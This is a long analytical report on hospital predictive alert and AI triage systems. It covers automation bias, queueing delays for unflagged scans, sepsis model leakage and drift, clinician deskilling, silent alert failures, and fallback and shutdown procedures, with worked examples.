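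Physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and judged 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, which is reassuring about red alerts. The review didn't cover green signals, so it didn't measure how many dangerous decisions the tool approved.

### Remedies and their evidence

Most proposed remedies were designed for wrong advice. Fewer of them can do anything about silence.

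| Remedy | Wrong alert | Silence | Evidence from live care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement first | May help | May help | Used in PRAIM, but not compared with the opposite order |
| Show no "low risk" label | No effect | Helps only partly | Effect untested |
| Explain the prediction | Unreliable | Nothing to explain | Effect on over-reliance untested |
| Train staff | Helps somewhat | Unknown | Penda's coaching, for red alerts only |
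| State what the software doesn't cover | No effect | Doubtful | Effect untested |

**Recording a judgement first** means that clinicians write down what they think before they see the aid's answer, so they can't use it as a substitute for thinking. PRAIM's safety net worked this way. But clinicians can still change a right answer to a wrong one afterwards. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians gave an answer, saw a language model's response and answered again. When the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse. The odds ratio was 46, with an interval from 6 to more than 5,800, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is very uncertain.

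Having nurses record their own impression before they see the alerts looks more promising as a remedy for trusting silence than for following wrong alerts. If the woman's nurse had entered "looks flushed, worried" at noon before opening the alert screen, the hospital could have required a temperature check whether or not the software raised an alert. Nurses would have to type a little more for every patient, and no trial has shown that ward nurses would keep it up.

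**Removing the "low risk" label** makes sense because over-reliance is reportedly strongest when a machine calls a case normal, and radiologists in PRAIM spent less time on scans tagged "normal". But Lyell's students saw no reassuring label and still missed dangerous drugs more often when they thought the system was checking. People who know that an aid gives warnings can infer that no warning means it found no problem. Kaiser goes further by hiding the scores from ward staff, though its studies didn't measure whether this kept staff more alert.

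*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. In the study of rare blood diseases, showing physicians the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect of biased answers. The format of an explanation may matter, but *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that most research has neglected how explanations affect doctors' decisions. Explanations also can't help with a patient for whom the system shows nothing, because there is no prediction to explain.

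**Training** has mixed results. *Check the box!*, a study of automated hiring, cites flight-simulator research in which people did better after learning about automation bias and being encouraged to check the system. Making people responsible for their accuracy also helped, but working in pairs didn't, which is a warning for hospitals that rely on a second person to catch mistakes. The 44 physicians still did worse with faulty advice despite 20 hours of AI training, as did Lyell's students despite instructions to verify every alert. Both groups might have done even worse without this preparation.

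Clinicians may learn more from using real tools than from a course. In the deferral study, clinicians who had never used decision-support software missed 30% of needed treatments without the model and 43% when it deferred. For those who had used such software, the rates were 35% and 37%. This group was also older and included more physicians, so experience with the software may not explain the difference. Medical schools have started to teach the subject, and *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot that combined a lecture with a chatbot exercise.

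**Stating what the software doesn't cover** is the cheapest remedy, and regulators like it: the FDA's letter about stroke software relied on it. The closest test used the message "the model defers to you", and clinicians who had just confirmed what it meant still missed more treatments. A specific instruction, such as "this tool does not look for bleeding; check the abdomen", might work better than a general disclaimer, but staff could stop reading it after a week.

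Recording a judgement first is the most promising of the five measures, because it is the only one that gives staff a reason to act when the software gives no alert. A hospital could test it together with a neutral message. When there is no alert, staff on half the wards, chosen at random, would see a green tick. Staff on the other wards would first enter how concerned they are about the patient, and then see only "data checked at 2.05 pm", which confirms that the software is running but not that the patient is well. The hospital could then compare how soon unflagged patients who deteriorate get help in each group, to see whether the change helps enough to justify the extra typing.

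## Effects on patients without an alert and on routine care

Even if the software never makes staff less vigilant, patients without an alert can get worse care because they share doctors and nurses with the patients who have one. This is easiest to measure in radiology, where scans wait in a list and computers record when each one arrives and when someone reports it.

### Waiting behind flagged scans

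Suppose one radiologist reads scans in order of arrival, takes 10 minutes per scan on average and is busy 80% of the time. The hospital then adds software that flags one scan in five, and the radiologist reads flagged scans first. Queueing theory gives the average waits:

Wait without software = *b* × *S* ÷ (1 − *b*)

Wait if flagged = *b* × *S* ÷ (1 − *p*)

Wait if not flagged = *b* × *S* ÷ ((1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*))

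*S* is the average reading time, *b* is the share of time the radiologist is busy, and *p* is the share of time spent on flagged scans, here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Without the software, scans wait 40 minutes on average. With it, flagged scans wait 9.5 minutes and the rest wait 47.6 minutes.

A new scan has an 80% chance of arriving while the radiologist is reading another, and that read has 10 minutes left on average, so the expected delay is 8 minutes. A flagged scan also waits for any flagged scans already in line. If flagged scans wait *W* minutes on average, those in line take an average of 0.16*W* minutes to read. So *W* = 8 + 0.16*W*, which gives about 9.5 minutes.

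An unflagged scan has 40 minutes of work ahead of it when it arrives, the same as without the software, because changing the order doesn't change the amount of work. But it also has to wait for flagged scans that arrive after it, which add 0.16*W* minutes to its total wait of *W* minutes. So *W* = 40 + 0.16*W*, which gives a wait of 47.6 minutes.

The average over all scans is still 40 minutes, so flagging only moves waiting time from some patients to others. An urgent scan that the software misses waits about 8 minutes longer than it would without the software. Once alerts for other patients change the reading order, the FDA's reasoning when it authorised ContaCT no longer holds. It had reasoned that a missed stroke faced no added risk because the usual workflow still applied.

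Urgent patients as a group still gain if the software flags their scans more often than scans in general. In this example, a sensitivity above 20% is enough. Urgent patients whom the software misses lose out, as do those with conditions it doesn't look for.

The busier the radiologist, the more both sides have at stake:

| Radiologist busy | Wait without software | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
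| 50% | 10 min | 6 min | 11 min |
| 80% | 40 min | 10 min | 48 min |
| 90% | 90 min | 11 min | 110 min |

These formulas assume that scans arrive at random, that reading times follow an exponential distribution (many short reads and a few long ones), and that the radiologist finishes each scan before starting another. If the radiologist instead sets aside an unflagged scan whenever a flagged one arrives, flagged scans wait about 2 minutes and unflagged ones wait nearly 50 minutes.

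FDA researchers made that second assumption in their first model of the problem, *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023). They considered software with 95% sensitivity in a department much like the one above, where 10% of patients have the disease. Patients with the disease wait 36 minutes less on average. (The paper's text puts the saving at about an hour, which can't be right because the original wait is only 40 minutes.) The 5% of them whom the software misses wait nearly 10 minutes more.

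### Urgent conditions that no software looks for

*A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extended the FDA model to departments that run several tools at once. In one example, one tool checks a list of brain scans for large vessel occlusion and another checks it for subdural haemorrhage (bleeding beneath the brain's outer covering). Neither tool checks for subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding into the space around the brain), which is also an emergency.

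The researchers took each tool's accuracy from the average of products the FDA had cleared, and assumed reads of 30 minutes. With those inputs and one radiologist busy 80% of the time, the formulas above give these average waits:

| Condition | Tool looks for it? | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vessel occlusion | Yes | 120 min | 38 min |
| Subdural haemorrhage | Yes | 120 min | 37 min |
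| Subarachnoid haemorrhage | No | 120 min | 139 min |

Scans that neither tool flags wait 147 minutes on average. The average wait is slightly shorter for subarachnoid haemorrhage because the subdural tool wrongly flags about 7% of those scans.

A company that tests its stroke tool only on stroke patients will not detect the 19-minute delay. Mastrianni and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had measured such delays, although the FDA had cleared more than 87 triage devices. They haven't confirmed their own figures in a hospital, because that would require knowing the diagnosis and timing of every scan on the list.

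### What hospitals have measured

Most departments probably take less than 30 minutes to read a scan. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, estimated reading times at the University of Chicago from the time between consecutive finished reports. Trainee radiologists took an average of 12.1 minutes for a chest scan that showed a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), 11.4 minutes for one that didn't, and 6.1 minutes for other scans. If each read took 10 minutes instead of 30, every wait in the table above would be a third as long, and the added delay for subarachnoid haemorrhage would be about 6 minutes.

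An exponential curve fitted the reading times closely for most kinds of scan. It fitted less well for scans with an embolism, but each trainee had read few of those.

The Chicago researchers also compared reports from before and after the hospital began using software to flag embolisms. In working hours, the average time from scan to first report for patients with an embolism fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes. At night and on weekends it hardly changed. Queueing theory explains the difference well. If three radiologists shared the list, they would have been busy about 94% of the time in working hours and 64% of the time otherwise. The queue would therefore have been shorter outside working hours, and moving a scan to the front would have saved little time.

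But the agreement with theory is weaker than it looks. The department had three or four radiologists on site, and with four the model predicts almost no saving even in working hours. The researchers also had to discard about a third of the scans because the recorded times showed the report finished before the scan.

Thompson and colleagues did not report how long unflagged scans waited, but their figures suggest that flagging delayed them very little. The software flagged only about 1 in 200 of all the scans on the list. The time saved on each flagged scan, spread over the other 199, comes to well under a minute per scan.

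The added delay for patients without an alert is much longer when software moves a large share of the list. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated a Hamburg hospital where 69% of chest X-rays showed at least one of the eight findings the software ranked. The average time to a report fell from 80 to 36 minutes for a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, but rose from 80 to 114 minutes for normal X-rays. The longest wait for a pneumothorax also rose, from about 15 hours to nearly 20, because the software missed 18% of these cases and sent them to the back of the list.

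A hospital can avoid this trade-off if it also makes reading faster. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) describe a study in which eight radiologists at a hospital in Singapore read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, then read them again at least four weeks later with software that sorted the list and drafted the reports. With the software, the average time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 876 to 82 minutes, and it fell for every group, including X-rays the software called normal.

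For those normal films, the median time radiologists spent per film fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds. Much of the saving may have come from less typing, since the software wrote the draft. But the study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the radiologists also looked less carefully. They deleted at least one of the software's findings in 47% of films and added a finding it hadn't flagged in 3%. This could mean the software missed very little, or that radiologists were better at rejecting its suggestions than at finding what it had missed.

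### Alerts that create new work

On a ward, an alert usually gives staff a new task instead of reordering existing ones, and this delays other patients more. For example, if a nurse is busy 80% of the time with tasks of 10 minutes each, a new request waits 40 minutes on average. If alerts then add 24 minutes of work to an eight-hour shift, and the nurse always does that work first, the nurse is busy 85% of the time. The same formulas give an average wait of 60 minutes for everything else, which is 50% longer than before.

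Real nurses combine tasks, put off paperwork and skip breaks instead of working through a list like this, so some of the burden will be work left undone. An alert can also save time, because a cardiac arrest it prevents would have occupied several people for much longer than 24 minutes. Still, the example shows why a hospital shouldn't judge the burden of alerts by the minutes spent on them.

The effect on patients without an alert also matters when choosing a threshold. In the earlier example of 400 ward patients, the lower threshold produced 17 more alerts a day than the higher one. At 20 minutes each, the extra alerts would take nearly six hours of staff time a day away from other patients.

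The best evidence on patients without alerts is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether alerts harm them by taking up ward nurses' time. At Kaiser, the risk of death barely changed among patients who never reached the alert threshold, and RWJBarnabas also found no change among patients just below its own threshold. But Kaiser had hired nurses to answer the alerts, so its ward nurses had little extra to do. A hospital that gives the same alerts to its existing staff can't assume the same result.

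### Scores that depend on the care they supplement

Routine care also supplies the data an alert system needs, including clues about what staff already suspect. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the first Epic sepsis model relied on such clues. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

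| Scores counted | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before that point and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Patients developed sepsis in 4.9% of the stays. An alert with a positive predictive value of 5% is therefore no better than choosing a patient at random. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the definition, so the model could have learned from their orders.

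The last row is a slightly unfair measure of the model because the model has less data early in a stay. Half of the patients with sepsis met the definition within five hours of admission, while many of the others had days to reach a high score. Epic's second version also did much better in the similar test described earlier, losing only a little accuracy. The first version's result shows what can happen to a learned model, and a hospital can check its own model the same way.

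Epic replied that other organisations had used the same model and published good results for patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Both findings could be true. If a doctor orders a blood culture and the software then alerts the nurse, treatment may start sooner even though the alert detected nothing new. But that benefit depends on a doctor having already suspected sepsis.

The way researchers date sepsis can also hide how late a model's alerts are. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which many developers use to train their models. A model that alerts 4 hours before that point is counted as early, but its alert comes 3 hours after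 these clinicians would have started treatment. People answering questions about sepsis may suspect it sooner than they would on a ward, so the true gap is probably smaller.

### CONCERN and the nurse's extra checks

A system called CONCERN is designed to detect clinicians' suspicions from how often nurses check and write about a patient, whereas Epic's model seems to have picked them up by accident. Mortality was lower with CONCERN in the randomised trial on 74 American hospital units. The work appeared in *Nature Medicine*, according to *Nurses as guardians of time*, a review of nursing for older patients.

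*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, by CONCERN's developers, describes how a worried nurse could circle a reading in red on a paper chart or clip a coloured note to the front. In an electronic record, the nurse types a comment that other staff rarely open. According to the trial's protocol, CONCERN uses machine learning and language processing to find such signs of worry and turn them into a score for the whole team. Much of its benefit may therefore come from passing on a worry that a nurse already had.

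That makes the score vulnerable to cuts in nursing staff. A much simpler hypothetical version would alert whenever a nurse records extra checks. Among 1,000 patients, 50 will deteriorate, and nurses worry about 30 of them and 50 of the other 950. The hospital then cuts staff, and nurses have time for extra checks on only half of the patients they worry about.

| | Before the cut | After the cut |
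|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients with an alert | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Other patients with an alert | 50 of 950 | 25 of 950 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 38% | 38% |

The system now misses 15 more deteriorating patients, and those 15 no longer get extra checks. But a manager who looks only at the alerts will see half as many as before, with the same share correct, and could easily conclude that the patients had become less ill.

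Cutting the scheduled checks causes a different error, in which the model misses a nurse's concern. Suppose a hospital reduces scheduled vital signs from six sets a day to four. A worried nurse who adds two sets brings the total back to six, which was normal in the model's training data. The CONCERN model uses more than a simple count, so it may perform better than this example suggests, but a trial that added the score to existing nursing can't show how it would perform with fewer scheduled checks.

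Simpler scores have the same weakness. If nurses had missed the 2 pm check on the woman on the surgical ward, the software would still have had her total of 1 from 10 am and would not have sent an alert. An alert system that relies on nurses' readings isn't an independent backup for nurses, since the two can fail together. If a hospital uses good results from such a system to justify fewer checks, it removes some of the checks that helped produce those results.

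### Whether staff lose skill

Staff who use software for months may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen.

Four Polish centres began routinely using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after that date. The 19 doctors who took part had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

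| Colonoscopies without the software | Before it arrived | After it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Doctor found at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower once the software was introduced, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Older patients and men have more adenomas, so without this adjustment a change in the mix of patients could have produced a similar fall.

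The study design does not rule out other explanations. The two groups were different patients examined at different times, and every centre introduced the software, so there was no comparison centre to check whether detection was falling anyway. The study ran from September 2021 to March 2022, during the pandemic, when the reasons for sending patients to colonoscopy may have been changing. After introducing the software, the centres chose at random which colonoscopies would use it. This stopped doctors from saving it for difficult patients, but it did not make the earlier patients comparable with the later ones.

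Even if the fall is real, it may reflect a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill. Doctors who have done thousands of colonoscopies seem unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma within a few months, but they may have got used to waiting for the software to mark one and searched less actively when it was off. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance was partly to blame, as Rogelberg (2025) reports in *Fortune*. Doctors could probably correct a lapse of attention quickly, without the retraining that a lost skill requires. Trainees are a separate worry, since they may never acquire the skill.

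A stronger study would install the software at a randomly chosen half of a group of centres and later test all the doctors without it. Until someone does that, the Polish result is a good reason to look for the problem elsewhere, but it is weak evidence of the problem's size. The Polish study also concerns software that monitors an entire procedure, and it is less clear that an alert appearing a few times a week would make a ward nurse lose skill.

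On wards, alert systems may put staff habits at risk more than skills. Smith, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Automaticity and Habit in Recognition and Responses to Clinical Deterioration*, surveyed 220 ward nursing staff in the UK, Singapore and Finland about 22 tasks involved in spotting sick patients and getting help. Average scores for how automatic the tasks were ranged from 3.5 to 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. Assessing consciousness and recording vital signs were the most automatic, and asking relatives how the patient seemed was among the least.

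Habits form when people repeat an action in the same circumstances, and they can protect patients. In the San Francisco trial of fewer night checks, staff still took about a third of the cancelled readings, apparently out of habit. If nurses come to check patients in response to alerts rather than at set times, such as 2 pm, that protection may weaken. This worry is reasonable but has no direct evidence, because Smith and colleagues relied on what staff said about themselves and didn't study predictive alerts.

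### Protecting routine care

The simplest protection is a minimum schedule of checks that no learned score can reduce. It keeps staff in the habit of checking patients and supplies the readings the software needs. The hospital also has to measure whether the checks happen on time, because every check can slip by an hour while the schedule stays in force. To see whether alerts cause delays, the hospital can first run the system in silent mode, with alerts hidden from staff, and record how late the checks are on shifts that would have had many alerts. If checks on such shifts run 10 minutes late in silent mode and 40 minutes late once staff see the alerts, the alerts are probably taking time from other patients. This method is better than comparing shifts with many alerts to shifts with few, which would be misleading because shifts with many alerts also have sicker patients.

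Reserving staff to answer alerts keeps the extra work off the ward, but it is expensive. Kaiser's figure is 4.2 full-time nurses per hospital. The protection disappears if wards borrow the nurse whenever they are short of staff, since extra work lengthens waits the most at those times. A hospital that can't afford a reserved nurse can limit the number of alerts per shift, but it will then miss some patients.

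A hospital can set a maximum wait for scans on a list. In the Hamburg simulation, Baltruschat and colleagues moved any X-ray that had waited too long to the front of the list. This cut the longest wait for a pneumothorax from nearly 20 hours to about 16 and raised the average wait by 3 minutes. The longest wait was still over an hour longer than with no software, so the rule reduces the harm to missed patients but does not eliminate it. Normal X-rays still took 114 minutes on average.

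Regular practice without the tool might preserve skill, although the Polish study didn't test this. A colonoscopy centre could switch the software off for a random 5% of procedures, which would also show how well its doctors do unaided, but the patients in that 5% would lose whatever benefit the software brings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the centre would need about 820 unaided procedures before the software arrived and 820 after. A centre that does 5,000 colonoscopies a year would take more than three years to collect the second group, so several centres would have to pool their results to get an answer sooner. Doctors could instead be tested on recorded procedures, which wouldn't affect patients' care, but doctors who know they are being tested may search harder than usual.

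Hospitals should also track what happens to patients who never have an alert. Running the system in silent mode, when staff can't see its alerts, provides a baseline by identifying the patients who would have had none. The alert threshold must stay the same once staff can see alerts, or the two groups won't be comparable. Even then, a problem takes a long time to show up in deaths and emergencies. If the true rate of deterioration among patients without an alert rises from 1.2% to 1.5%, a hospital needs about 23,000 of these patients in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

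Delays should show up sooner. A hospital can measure the time from a patient's first abnormal reading to a doctor's visit, before and after the alerts go live. It can also review every cardiac arrest in a patient who had no alert. The reviewer should find out whether the scheduled checks took place on time, whether anyone had been worried about the patient, and how many alerts the patient's nurse was answering that hour.

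## Failure, drift and switching the system off

A nurse on a surgical ward checks the screen at 2 pm and sees no alert for her patient. The screen would look the same whether the model had given the patient a low score, had used her 10 am readings because the new ones hadn't arrived, had stopped receiving laboratory results through the record, or had been down since the server crashed an hour ago.

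### What silence can hide

A model can keep producing scores after its data feed breaks. Hourani, Jakubowska and Małyszko (2026), in *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time*, describe a model that predicts kidney injury from 61 items in the record, even if some are missing. The researchers deliberately left the gaps in because doctors order some tests mainly when they are worried, so a missing test is a clue. But if the laboratory feed fails, every patient starts to resemble one whose doctors aren't worried, and scores could fall for that reason alone.

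Counting alerts is a slow way to notice that a system has stopped. If a working system sends alerts at random, averaging *r* a day, the chance of seeing none for *t* days is e^(−*rt*), which drops to 1% after 4.6 ÷ *r* days.

| Alerts per day | Time without alerts before chance is an unlikely explanation |
|---|---|
| 24 | 5 hours |
| 6 | 18 hours |
| 2 | 55 hours |

The first two rows roughly match the lower and higher thresholds in the earlier example of 400 ward patients, and the third is the rate at a typical Kaiser hospital. A higher threshold therefore makes a total failure harder to notice. Partial failures are even harder to notice. If one ward in ten loses its feed, a hospital that usually has 24 alerts a day will have about 22, which would not seem unusual.

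### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. All four involved fixed rules.

| Alert | Fault lasted | Estimated error | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | Over 3 years | 9,774 alerts missing | By chance, in a demonstration |
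| Lead test for two-year-olds | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing | Researchers' graph |
| All reminders, after an upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Users complained |
| Drugs such as aspirin for heart disease | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users complained |

Amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug, can disturb the thyroid gland. The rule suggested a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for a year without having one. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code, so their alerts still appeared. New patients had the new code, but the rule would not have applied to them for a year. After that, the number of alerts gradually fell as new patients replaced old ones. Over the whole period, the hospital still got 71% of the alerts it should have had.

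Wright found the fault in February 2013, when he was showing the system to other researchers and the alert failed to appear for his test patients. Staff fixed it the next day.

His team then graphed all 201 active alerts and saw that the alert for lead tests had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. The hospital's log listed no change to the rule since 2006, and a second, automatic log was faulty. The team had to restore old backup tapes to find the cause. Someone had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status without filling in any values, so the rule could never be satisfied. Someone later removed the conditions, again without recording it.

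People noticed extra alerts much faster than missing ones. After the software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy carried reminders for a mammogram and a cholesterol test. A doctor who sees such reminders can complain about them, but has no reason to think about a thyroid reminder that never appears.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 doctors in charge of information technology at American health care organisations. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction, and 24 said users' reports were one of the ways they found out. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey can't show how common malfunctions are. But it suggests that hospitals rely on users' reports, the method least likely to find missing alerts.

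Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, looked for similar failures in Oregon. They plotted five years of data for 226 alerts and confirmed four malfunctions, none of which users or analysts had noticed. One was a flu vaccine reminder that staff switched off after each flu season and twice forgot to switch back on. Another applied only to a clinic that no longer existed in the record system.

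They also tried control charts, which raise an alarm when a count moves outside its usual range. The charts caught 18 of the 19 oddities that an expert had seen in the graphs and that the method could handle, but they also flagged 44 alerts in which the expert had seen nothing odd. Of the expert's own 21 finds, only four were confirmed malfunctions, while eight had innocent explanations and nine remained unexplained. People who monitor alert systems therefore have the same trouble with false alarms as nurses do.

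A learned model has more ways to fail because it depends on more data. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) collects nine malfunctions that involved just one kind of data, the route by which a patient takes a drug.

### A fallback procedure

A hospital could prepare for these failures with the following steps. The times are invented.

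1. **Send a test signal.** Every hour, the software processes an invented patient whose readings should set off an alert. The alert must reach a phone at the end of the normal route. If it doesn't arrive within ten minutes, a separate computer raises an alarm.
2. **Check the age of the data.** The software compares each patient's latest readings with the schedule. If the woman's 2 pm readings aren't in the record by 3 pm, they are late.
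3. **Show that the score is missing.** The screen replaces her old score with "score unavailable since 2 pm, use NEWS2".
4. **Tell a named person.** The alarm goes to a role that someone fills day and night, such as the senior nurse in charge of the hospital. That nurse tells the wards and declares the fallback in force.
5. **Score by hand.** Ward nurses add up NEWS2 on paper and call for help at the usual totals.
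6. **Review the gap.** Once the system works again, someone runs it on the readings taken during the failure, and staff see every patient who would have had an alert.

Staff should regularly create new test patients for the test signal, using the same screens they use for real patients, and include at least one for each ward and data feed. A test patient entered before November 2009 would have had the old amiodarone code and passed every test for three years.

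Hiding scores whenever something is missing would also go too far. In Hourani and colleagues' data, several blood tests were missing about 25% to 44% of the time, compared with at most 7% for the core vital signs. The hospital can require recent vital signs for each patient and monitor the laboratory feed as a whole, with an alarm if results stop arriving. Clinicians in the deferral experiment treated a withheld prediction much like a low one, so the wording of the message shown in place of a score also matters. A message that gives the nurse a next step should be harder to mistake for good news.

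The last step usually takes little work. At 24 alerts a day, a six-hour failure means about six missed alerts, of which one is true. Staff should start with patients still on the wards, because one of them may be deteriorating.

### Evidence from record-system outages

Most research on downtime concerns failures of the whole electronic record, which do more damage than the loss of one alert system. A study cited in *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* found that surgical patients exposed to downtime spent 10% longer in the operating room and 4% longer in hospital afterwards. These delays are modest on average, but a few patients may still have come to serious harm.

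Incident reports can miss such patients. After the breakdown described in *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, the hospital reviewed its incident reports and concluded that nobody had come to harm. But junior doctors described patients they thought had been at risk, for instance because staff had not always checked whether an infection was resistant to the patient's antibiotic. Some staff thought that only luck and extra working hours had prevented a major incident. Staff can file an incident report only if they notice a problem and have time to write it down, so the sixth step should start from patients' readings.

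Outages can also last longer than a paper system was designed to cover. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* describes a Swedish county of 457,000 people whose record system failed for several days, with no clear timetable for repair. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports disruption at 759 hospitals, which the researchers detected from outside by checking whether the hospitals' internet services responded. The computer that waits for a hospital's test signal needs to be similarly independent of the alert system, because one bad update can stop both if they run the same software.

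A planned shutdown is much easier to manage. In *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications*, a hospital with 1,936 inpatients turned off its system from 2:00 to 3:30 am and gave staff one separate program for looking up records and another for prescribing. The look-up program had 260 users. Staff issued 22 prescriptions, which took an average of under 19 minutes to carry out. The quiet hour and advance notice made this close to a best case, but planned shutdowns are still a good opportunity to practise scoring by hand.

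The fallback works only if nurses still take the readings. A hospital that has used its model to justify fewer checks has no safe fallback, because nurses can't score a patient by hand at 2 pm if nobody takes readings until 10 pm.

### The surge in sepsis alerts in 2020

Drift can also make a system go wrong while all its parts are working, and the arrival of Covid-19 was an extreme test of this. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the first Epic sepsis model before and after each health system's first Covid-19 case.

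| All 24 hospitals | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this explains only part of the increase. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have had an alert, the share of patients with alerts would have risen to just 14% (953 out of 6,634). The rest of the increase must have come from patients who were sicker, or whom the model scored as more likely to have sepsis.

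Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the university paused them in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient. Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the extra alerts were wrong. Many may have correctly identified patients in danger, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave died or needed intensive care. But hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections. Even an accurate alert is worth switching off if it prompts the wrong treatment for a patient everyone already knows is ill.

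Drift can reduce a model's performance only slightly. Hourani and colleagues tested their kidney model on intensive care stays from 2020 to 2022, and its area under the curve fell from 0.88 to 0.84. The test used stored records, so it doesn't show how many alerts nurses would have received.

### Stopping and restarting a system

There is little tested practice to copy, so what follows is a proposal. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) found only 18 studies of clinical AI after its development, with little direct evidence from live use.

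The senior nurse who receives failure alarms should be able to switch alerts off immediately, without waiting for a meeting. The committee that owns the system can decide the next day whether they stay off. Pausing an additive alert returns patients to existing care, so a mistaken pause usually does less harm than a week of misleading alerts. Ward nurses need an easy way to report problems, because their complaints prompted Michigan's pause.

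Reasons to pause should include two missed test signals in a row, a report that an alert led to serious harm, and an unusual number of alerts. An unusual number is hard to define. The 24 hospitals averaged about 40 alerts a day each before the surge and 57 during it. If daily counts vary only by chance, their standard deviation is about √40, or 6.3. A control chart with its limit three standard deviations above the average, at 59, would not have raised an alarm on most days of the surge.

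Another common rule raises an alarm after eight days in a row on the same side of the average. It would have caught the surge in a little over a week. But a run of that length also happens by chance about once every 255 days, so a hospital that applied the rule to 200 different alerts would get almost one false alarm a day. It makes sense to reserve this more sensitive rule for the few alerts that matter most.

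Restarting should take longer than stopping. The hospital first finds and fixes the cause, which may lie in the staff's response rather than the model. It then runs the model in silent mode on current patients and sets a new threshold if necessary. Estimating a positive predictive value of 17% to within 5 percentage points takes about 220 alerts, or nine days at 24 alerts a day. Alerts can then return on one ward before the others. Someone must tell staff the date alerts resume, because people who think the system is off won't look for them.

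### When a successful alert looks inaccurate

A hospital that judges its alerts by how often flagged patients deteriorate can switch off a system that works. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help. Staff respond to every alert and prevent half of these deteriorations. Only 20 patients then deteriorate, so the observed positive predictive value falls from 40% to 20%, although the model is as good as before.

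Real drift can produce the same figure. The table adds 900 patients without an alert.

| | No response yet | Response works | Model gets worse, response useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 | 40 of 900 |
| Observed positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Observed sensitivity | 67% | 50% | 33% |
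| All patients who deteriorate | 60 | 40 | 60 |

In this example, the last row distinguishes success from failure because everything else stays constant. On a real ward, that total also changes with the season and the mix of patients.

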